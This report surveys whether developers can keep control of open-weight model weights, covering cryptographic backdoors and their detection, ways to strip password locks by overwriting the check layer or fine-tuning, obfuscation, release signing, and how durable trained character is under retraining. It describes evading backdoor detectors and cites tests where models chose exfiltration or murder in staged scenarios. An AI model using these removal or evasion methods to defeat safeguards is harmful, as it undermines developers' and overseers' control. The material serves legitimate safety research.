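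In the easy version of the test, all but one of the secret weights were zero, so the rule depended on a single position in the list. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker and the defender trained on the same number of examples.

| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen random weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

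Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. With the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples correctly, so they had memorized many examples without finding the rule. The hard rule is cryptographically strong only for much longer lists, so this experiment shows the limits of ordinary fine-tuning rather than testing real cryptography. Three backdoors from earlier research, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, gave results similar to those for the easy rule. The attacker's average accuracy was between 79 and 90 per cent, and the defender's was never more than two percentage points lower.

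The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which don't come with a model's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to recover part of a trigger without such examples. The method compares a suspect model with its base model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. It then subtracts the effect that is normal for clean fine-tuned versions of the same base. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

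Khilar's method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. It failed when an attacker added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, and the backdoor still worked every time. The method also needs a trusted base model, so it is useful against someone who tampers with a known release. If the developer planted a backdoor before publishing anything, there would be no clean version to compare against.

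These results limit what poisoned training data can do, but developers also choose the random numbers and can write the weights directly, which is how the cryptographic backdoors in the table work. Khilar cites a paper in which Bogdanov and colleagues prove a still stronger result, that attackers who construct the weights can give certain deep networks backdoors that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect.

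### Removing a lock without guessing the key

Suppose a developer publishes a model that refuses certain requests unless the prompt contains a 128-bit key. There are 2^128 possible keys, so finding the right one by guessing takes about 2^127 (1.7 × 10^38) attempts on average. Even a million chips, each making 400 trillion guesses per second, would need about 13 billion years.

The key is this hard to find only if it isn't in the file. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that if a model simply compares the input with a stored password, anyone with the weights can read the password. A careful developer would instead store a version of the password scrambled with a one-way function, then have the model scramble the input the same way and compare the two.

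But the holder doesn't need the key. Suppose the check produces a number c, which is 1 if the key is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model calculates

output = c × answer + (1 − c) × refusal

A holder can overwrite the layer that produces c so that it always outputs 1. The model then answers everyone, with or without the key. Setting c to 0 instead would disable the hidden behaviour for everyone, including the developer. Both edits are quick and require no guessing.

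The developer could prevent the first edit by encrypting the weights that produce the answers and using the key to decrypt them. Forcing c to 1 would then produce nonsense. But encrypted weights are in effect unpublished, and a holder can still train replacements.

#### When the check is hard to separate

A check is easy to remove when it has its own layers, because the holder can cut them out and leave the rest of the model alone. It's harder to remove when the same weights also do useful work. In one of Khilar's experiments, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time after every weight that the method had examined was restored to its original value, so it evidently depended on weights other than the ones that revealed the trigger.

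A holder could erase more of the model, but the model would lose more of its ability and might need fine-tuning to recover it. The holder could instead distil the model into a student using ordinary prompts. The training data would contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour it produces, so the student would have nothing to learn them from. This removes a backdoor without anyone having to find it, but it doesn't help a holder who wants to use the hidden behaviour.

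Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a way to build a network that gradient descent cannot change. The developer makes three identical copies of the network and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. If each copy outputs 1, the total is 3, which is above the unit's threshold of 1.5, so the unit outputs 1. Changing any single weight can affect only one copy, so the total is still at least 2 and the output stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, and a training step leaves the weights unchanged.

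This is a perfect safeguard only if holders can do nothing except run gradient descent. A holder can also delete two copies and the voting unit, which leaves the original network as easy to train as before. The design has no key, so the developer would have to do the same to train it. The proof also applies only to networks that vote 0 or 1, whereas a language model outputs probabilities.

#### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

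Holders can sometimes disable a backdoor by changing how they use the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the outputs. The noise disrupts a trigger that depends on small, exact changes to the input. This works only if the holder knows roughly how large those changes are. A developer who knows how much noise to expect can also design a trigger that survives it.

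*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor's effects just by querying the model, without detecting the backdoor. The methods draw on random self-reducibility, which means working out the answer to one question from the answers to other, random questions.

For example, suppose a model should double its input but has a backdoor that makes it give a wrong answer for 7. The user picks a random number, such as 20, and asks the model to double 20 and 27, which is 20 + 7. Subtracting the answers gives 54 − 40 = 14, the correct result for 7, without the user submitting the trigger. This works because the correct answers follow a known mathematical pattern. A request for an essay has no comparable pattern, so the method is poorly suited to most of what people ask language models to do.

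### Do password-locked models make changes cheaper for the developer?

A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created such models to find out whether safety testers could uncover hidden abilities. Their experiments also show how much effort a holder needs to restore the good performance without the developer's password.

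To lock a model's programming ability, for example, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on two sets of examples. In one, the password appeared before and after each problem, and the answer came from a strong model. In the other, there was no password, and the answer came from a much weaker model with 1 billion weights. The locked model learned to imitate the strong model when the prompt contained the password and the weak model when it didn't. The researchers also locked models' ability to do mathematics, find mistakes in code and answer multiple-choice questions.

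They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password:

| What the person unlocking the model had | Result |
|---|---|
| One good answer, for tasks with long answers | Often restored most of the hidden ability |
| A few hundred good answers, for multiple-choice questions | Restored most of the hidden ability |
| Answers from a mediocre model | Restored part of it |
| Good answers in one area of mathematics | Unlocked the other areas too |
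| No good answers, but a way to score attempts | Restored most of it for the two programming tasks, less for mathematics |

Fine-tuning on one subject sometimes unlocked another, even when the researchers had given each subject its own password. The multiple-choice questions took more examples, perhaps because a single letter seems to teach the model less than a long answer does.

For the last row of the table, the researchers used reinforcement learning. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. Reinforcement learning only works if the locked model sometimes gets an answer right. The locked mathematics model imitated a weak model that rarely did, so there were few correct solutions to reward. When the researchers locked a model so that it produced random tokens without the password, reinforcement learning failed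 completely.

A developer might get a stronger lock by building it in from the start instead of adding it through fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this with tiny models of 18 million weights, which they trained to apply simple functions to lists of four digits. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models with a lock added later, but the total was still small.

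#### What the password is worth

Typing a password takes the developer almost no compute, so any fine-tuning makes the ratio of the holder's compute to the developer's enormous. The absolute amount of compute the holder needs is more informative. Ten passes through 512 demonstrations of 500 tokens each come to about 2.6 million tokens. By the compute formula, training a model with 7 billion weights on them takes about four and a half minutes on one chip, and the holder then has a model that needs no password.

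The password also doesn't help the developer change the weights. It triggers an ability the model already has, much as a backdoor key does. To teach the model something new, the developer has to fine-tune it, as anyone else would.

These experiments may make locks look weaker than they could be. Greenblatt and colleagues didn't try to make their locks resist fine-tuning, and they mention that a developer could combine a lock with a self-destructing model. Their locked models had also received special training in the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to bring out. But the attacks on tamper-resistant safeguards give little reason to expect that adding such a safeguard to a lock would help for long.

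SpecDef, the safeguard that stretches some of a model's weight matrices to slow training, is a better test of whether a secret can make a model easier to change. If a developer managed to hide which matrices it had stretched, it could undo the change in one calculation, while other holders would have to search for the matrices or work around them. The theorem by Rosati and colleagues implies that this advantage is limited, because adding layers can restore fast training without finding those matrices.

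### Would obfuscation stop holders from changing a model?

Obfuscation is the most ambitious cryptographic idea for protecting published weights. An obfuscated program does the same thing as the original at a similar speed, but its code is unintelligible. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish an obfuscated language model that people could run on their own computers without learning how it works. If obfuscation also kept others from using parts of the network as a starting point for new tasks, as they suggest it could, it would block fine-tuning.

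For this to work, having the code must be no more useful than being able to run it. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and colleagues called such a program a "virtual black box" and proved that no method can turn every program into one.

Their proof can be illustrated with two programs that share two long, random secret numbers, α and β:

- Program C outputs β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise.
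- Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β.

Someone who can only send inputs to C will almost certainly never guess α, so C seems to output 0 every time. But someone who has C's code can give it to D, and D outputs 1. This works however thoroughly α and β are scrambled in the code, because the scrambled code must still do what C does. The code therefore reveals something that running C does not. Combining C and D gives a program that nobody can turn into a virtual black box.

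#### What the impossibility result leaves open

Barak and colleagues designed their programs to be impossible to obfuscate, so the proof doesn't rule out obfuscating a particular language model. It also doesn't rule out weaker kinds of obfuscation. The best known is indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees only that if two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart. Cryptographers have proposed ways to achieve this, but all of them depend on unproven assumptions.

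This weaker promise doesn't specify which facts about a program will stay hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that obfuscating their signature backdoor wouldn't be enough to make it white-box undetectable. Kalavasis and colleagues later achieved white-box undetectability by comparing the backdoored model with a clean model that had also been obfuscated.

They also prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for circuits made of simple logic gates, it exists for neural networks too. The developer converts the network into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back. The researchers describe their constructions as purely theoretical. For a model with 8 billion weights, the circuit would need around 8 trillion gates per token before obfuscation adds any. Such a model does about 8 billion multiplications per token, and each multiplication of 16-bit numbers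 takes roughly a thousand gates.

#### Copying what the model does

Even if all these problems were solved and a developer could publish a language model as a perfect virtual black box, a holder could still distill it, because distillation only requires being able to run the model.

Obfuscation could increase the computation needed for distillation by making the teacher slower to run. In the earlier distillation example, generating 10 billion tokens took 1.6 × 10^20 operations, and training the student took 4.8 × 10^20.

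| Slowdown from obfuscation | Total operations for distillation | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 × 10^20 | 27 minutes |
| 100 times | 1.6 × 10^22 | 11 hours |
| 4,500 times | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3 weeks |

At a slowdown of about 4,500 times, distillation costs as much as training a new model from scratch, so slowing the teacher further would add no protection. Every legitimate user would suffer the same slowdown, and a reply that normally takes ten seconds would take more than 12 hours.

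A holder can also change what the model does without examining its internals. For example, a second program could rewrite the prompts or edit the answers. Or the holder could delete the file and use another model, which doesn't require understanding the first one.

Obfuscation could still save the developer work, but only in the way that any retained checkpoint does. The developer would fine-tune the readable original, while everyone else would have to distil the published version before fine-tuning it.

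### Signing official releases

A developer can also use a signing key to show which releases are official. The developer signs a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and publishes the signature with the model. Forging a signature for an altered file would be as hard as triggering Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor without the key.

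A developer can sign its model with a secret key, which other holders of the weights can't do without that key. This power doesn't depend on hiding anything in the weights. A hospital could refuse to install a model without a valid signature from its developer, and a website that hosts thousands of altered copies could use the signature to mark the official one.

However, an altered model still runs without a valid signature, and even harmless changes invalidate the original signature. For example, NVIDIA converted DeepSeek-V4-Pro to another four-bit format, which created a new file. A signature on DeepSeek's original would not cover that file, though NVIDIA could sign it.

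A valid signature also doesn't show that a model is safe. The company in the loan example could sign its model with the backdoor in it, and the bank's check would succeed. The bank would learn only that nobody had changed the file since the company signed it.

If someone steals the signing key, the developer can announce a new verification key and sign its releases again, but it can't replace a backdoor key built into weights it has already published.

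## Could a model's character resist retraining by others and stay correctable by its developer?

A model's character can partly survive fine-tuning on unrelated material, especially if the developer teaches it early in training. It is less likely to survive deliberate attempts to change it. Researchers have not yet shown a published model whose character is hard for others to change but easy for its developer to correct.

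### What character is and how developers train it

Character here means a model's stable values, manner and priorities, including which consideration takes priority when two conflict. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) defines it as a set of stable behavioural dispositions that shapes, among other things, how an agent handles ethically significant situations. The paper counts the system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and any filters around the model as part of its character. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the part of that character that came from training.

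In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) show how little whether a model refuses reveals about its character. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 with different personas and asked them where to buy steroids. All five printed answers are refusals, so a test that counts refusals would score them the same, but one mocks the question, another gently suggests healthier approaches and a third talks about rivers carving stone.

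Their training method has three stages:

1. The researchers write a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements describing the persona.
2. A teacher model answers prompts with the constitution in front of it, and the student model answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimization then makes the teacher's answers more probable and the student's own answers less so.
3. The student writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers fine-tune it on these 12,000 transcripts.

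They used this method to give 11 personas to three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion weights. To measure the effect, they had each model choose one trait from a pair without saying which, and had another model guess the choice from its answers. Before training, the three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After training with the "loving" constitution, it rose to 0.87, so the models had moved towards the same character.

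Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes a similar mixture for Claude models. Anthropic trains them on documents that reflect Claude's constitution and on good answers to difficult questions, and it uses reinforcement learning in varied settings. None of these steps requires secret knowledge, and Maiya and colleagues published their code, data and trained models.

### How well does character survive further training?

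Maiya and colleagues checked whether their personas survived prompts telling the model to stop role-playing, but their main tests don't include later fine-tuning. Other researchers have tested the effect of later fine-tuning, mostly with small experiments.

#### Training on unrelated material

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, used two published versions of Qwen3-32B. Another team had trained both to answer in the light of a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to reduce self-interested misconduct. One version had learned from example answers alone. The other had first gone through midtraining, which means continuing pretraining on documents about the values the developer wants.

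De la Fuente and Conmy measured how often each version chose murder or exfiltration (smuggling material out of a system) in staged scenarios. They then fine-tuned both on generic questions with answers written by Qwen itself. At the worst point, the version trained only on examples had lost 88 per cent of its improvement over the base model, while the midtrained version had lost 39 per cent. Scores on difficult science questions rose during the same training, so someone testing only the model's ability would have seen an improvement. Each result comes from a single run.

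Some of this kind of loss may have nothing to do with character. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested models trained to be less easily swayed by cues in a prompt. After 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the Gemma models lost between 19 and 45 per cent of that improvement. But the fine-tuning also made the original Gemma model easier to sway. Once the researchers subtracted that change, the remaining losses were too small to distinguish from chance.

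*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its researchers asked models to play a persona and repeatedly answer the same questions with ratings. Fine-tuning on insecure computer code reduced the stability of the answers by 75 per cent on average, but fine-tuning on secure code also reduced it by 60 per cent. The secure code mostly made ratings vary by one point, while the insecure code more often changed them by two or more. A test of character therefore needs a comparison model that gets the same extra training.

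Teaching values earlier seems to help them last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared two models that had the same post-training, one of which had extra text about well-behaved AI in its pretraining data. That model behaved badly in 9 per cent of tests, compared with 34 per cent for the other. The post-training wasn't designed to remove the values, however, so this is evidence that they can persist through further training, but not that they would survive a deliberate attempt to remove them.

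#### Training that contradicts the character

A small amount of directly contradictory training can undo a lot of midtraining. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models assign ships to trade routes. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice.

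When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit, this figure fell to 13 per cent. Those 164 examples contained 45,000 or 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures), less than 0.05 per cent of the midtraining text. In the reverse experiment, examples favouring the charter reduced a profit-seeking model's preference for profit from 92 to 46 per cent.

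In ordinary conversation, the altered model recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so someone who checked its character by asking about its values would have missed the change.

The contradictory examples came in the same stage that taught the model its task, so this was not an attack on a finished character. But it suggests why it is hard to make a model resist retraining by others while keeping it correctable by its developer. If 164 examples are enough for a developer to redirect a model, a stranger with the same examples can probably do it too.

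#### Does character training itself give protection?

*Context Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an attempt to corrupt the 11 personas from Maiya and colleagues' method. The researchers fine-tuned the models on bad advice. This can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of misconduct makes a model behave badly much more widely. On Qwen 2.5, every persona, even the humorous and poetic ones, reduced the rate of seriously misaligned answers. On Llama 3.1, most personas helped, but the sarcastic one made the misalignment much worse.

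Readers of the post pointed out that it lacked an important control, since any extra fine-tuning might make a model slower to change, whatever character it teaches. The researchers replied that they planned to test a "neutral" constitution, with statements about things like reading the user's message before responding. Until someone has run that test, it's unclear whether the protection comes from the model's character.

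### What carries over from tests of refusals and knowledge?

The main studies of tamper-resistant safeguards measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or lacks knowledge its developer tried to remove, not its character. TAR and RepNoise, for example, could hold up perfectly in those tests even if someone with the weights made the model dishonest or contemptuous.

Some of their conclusions still apply to character because they don't depend on what the training teaches. Rescaling weights or adding layers can speed up training towards a new persona, just as it does towards compliance. Running an attack several times with shuffled examples is also as necessary for character as it was for refusals.

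A holder could also distil the model to escape its hardening, but the copy might inherit the character, and the holder would still have to fine-tune the copy to change that character. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on the outputs of their predecessors. Traits usually persisted or faded. With enough examples in each round, a mystical, effusive manner lasted for at least 20 rounds, even though each round started again from the original model and only text passed from one round to the next.

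Filtering the training data is the best-supported protection for knowledge, and in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* Stephen Casper recommends it as the first step towards a safe open-weight model. It does not carry over to character, because a developer would have to remove much of fiction and most internet arguments to filter out every example of cruelty or flattery.

A developer who wants to stop others from teaching a model biology can simulate an attacker who trains it on biology papers. Which attacks to simulate for character is much less clear, since someone with the weights could make the model colder, more partisan, more fawning or loyal to a particular company. Hardening the model against every change in character would also block people who want a harmless change of manner.

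A test would also need to cover these possibilities:

- **Ability may survive the attack.** *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models to have a malicious character hardly changed their scores on general knowledge. A self-destructing safeguard would have to create a connection between character and ability that doesn't exist naturally.
- **The holder may not need training.** *Persona vectors* describes directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and uses them to control changes in personality during training. OpenAI found a "misaligned persona" feature inside GPT-4o. A holder might be able to suppress or strengthen such a pattern, much as abliteration removes refusals.
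- **Character can differ between conversation and work.** *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* reports that Maiya and colleagues' personas became weaker when the models used tools instead of chatting. Researchers would need to measure both before and after retraining.

### Three ways to give the developer an advantage

A developer who wants to keep control of a model's character could make the published weights resist retraining and keep a private copy that is easier to retrain, make them resist retraining but build in a secret override, or not publish the weights at all.

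| Design | What the developer can do | What others can do | Source of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened weights with a retained checkpoint | Correct the private copy, harden it again and publish the result | Retrain the hardened version at extra cost, or distil it first | An easier starting point |
| Hardened weights with a secret override | Trigger planted behaviour wherever it can send the key | Run, distil or edit the model, including the part that checks the key | Knowledge of the key |
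| Weights kept on the developer's servers | Change the model for all customers at once | Send prompts, and train the model only if the provider allows it | Control of access |

#### A retained checkpoint

This design makes retraining more expensive for a holder than for the developer, but probably not by much. Changing the persona of a model with 8 billion weights takes about 20 minutes on one chip, or $0.67 at $2 an hour. If hardening makes this ten times as expensive for a holder, it costs $6.67. If hardening completely blocks direct fine-tuning, the holder can distil the model and fine-tune the copy. Distillation costs about $890 with the 10 billion tokens assumed earlier. A better copy or a larger model could cost much more, but a company that wants a different character might consider either price trivial.

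The developer pays $0.67 for the same change and then has to harden the corrected model before publishing it. Hardening could cost far more than the correction, so the developer might not save money on small, frequent corrections.

The design fails if someone breaks the hardening or steals the checkpoint. It also fails if the developer loses the checkpoint or goes out of business, because nobody would then have an easy way to correct the model.

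#### A secret override

An override could be a backdoor that makes the model follow the developer's instructions whenever they carry a valid signature. It would have the same weaknesses as other backdoors in published weights, since the developer can't send instructions to a stranger's copy and the stranger can edit out the signature check.

Even when the instruction works, it affects only how the model responds to that input. The weights stay the same, so the character returns when the instruction is removed. A permanent correction would still require training, which the key doesn't make any easier.

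The developer could instead train the model to be corrigible, which roughly means willing to accept correction. The LessWrong post *A list of research directions in character training* lists corrigibility as one possible aim for a model's constitution. But corrigibility is itself a trait, so anyone who holds the weights can train it away or make the model accept correction from someone else instead.

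An override also creates a new danger, because a thief who gets the key can use it on every copy within reach.

#### Weights on the developer's servers

Keeping the weights private gives the developer by far the strongest advantage, but only by preventing customers from becoming holders.

A provider weakens this advantage if it sells fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues note that customers can use it to remove safeguards from closed models and that the provider may struggle to monitor them. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* concludes that a closed model with a fine-tuning service carries risks closer to those of an open one. The provider can still refuse a fine-tuning job or close an account, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do.

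The advantage disappears if someone steals the weights. A competitor can also train its own model on ordinary answers to imitate the character. Customers have no protection from the developer, who can change or retire a character they rely on.

### Correcting a model after release

A developer cannot alter copies that people have downloaded. It can correct an open-weight model only by publishing a new version, which holders may ignore. When DeepSeek issued a new V4-Pro in August 2026, for example, the files people had downloaded in April did not change.

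Some holders will update because they want the improvement. Others may have no reason to, or may prefer the old character. Those who have fine-tuned the old version also have to repeat that work on the new one, unless they can transfer the correction directly:

corrected custom model = custom model + (new release − old release)

This means subtracting the old weights from the new ones, number by number, and adding the difference to the customized model. Baines and colleagues used a similar technique, which they call grafting, to take the changes from midtraining a base model and add them to the model's finished version. The method requires models of the same shape and might not preserve both sets of changes. If the developer has hardened the new release again, the difference would include the hardening.

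Even with full control of the weights, the developer can also be wrong about whether a correction has worked. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied three proposed remedies for emergent misalignment. The models passed the usual tests afterwards but behaved badly again when prompts resembled the original harmful training. A developer who publishes such a correction may have to publish another, and each new version leaves more old copies in circulation.

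### Should the developer have more power than holders?

Supporters of tamper resistance argue that it is worth having even if it only delays attackers. According to Stanford HAI's article, it is important to find ways to make models harder to misuse, even when attackers have privileged access to the weights. Qi and colleagues accept that current safeguards may make misuse harder in some cases.

The argument for making a model's character resist retraining is strongest when nobody is trying to do harm. De la Fuente and Conmy's fine-tuning was unrelated to the model's values but still removed most of them from one version. A business could do the same by accident while training a model to handle invoices. Midtraining reduced the loss of values, and it need not prevent the developer from deliberately changing them later. Delaying someone who is determined to change the character is useful only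 if somebody can use the extra time.

Qi and colleagues warn that poor tests can create a false sense of security and affect decisions about policy and release. Hossain and colleagues say the field has a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. The danger could be greater for character, because a model can endorse its old values in conversation while acting on new ones. A developer might then publish a model it would otherwise have kept private, wrongly believing that holders can't remove its character.

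Hardening can also hinder people who have legitimate reasons to adapt a model. Maiya and colleagues could study character only because they could retrain models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, and they made one persona deliberately malicious so that others could study it. If those companies had successfully hardened their models' characters, this research would have been more difficult or impossible.

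*Gradient Immunity* proposes a defence that offers a partial answer. It reports that when protected models were trained further on ordinary instructions, their internal separation of harmful from harmless text shifted at first and then settled. However, this training updated only the last five main layers and kept part of the defence frozen. A user who needs to change more of the model might not get the same result, and the test didn't involve changing the model's character.

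MacAskill and Davidson supply an argument for giving holders as much power as the developer, though they don't defend that position. They believe the best world probably contains AI systems with many different characters, and they warn that a model seen as carrying the values of one company or country could provoke a political backlash. Holders who can retrain a model don't have to accept its developer's values, and they can try to remove any loyalty the developer has hidden in it.

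One of the same essay's scenarios shows the harm that equal power could do. A general orders an AI to build a regiment loyal only to him so that he can stage a coup. In the better outcome, the AI refuses and reports him. If the general had the weights, he could train a version that obeyed.
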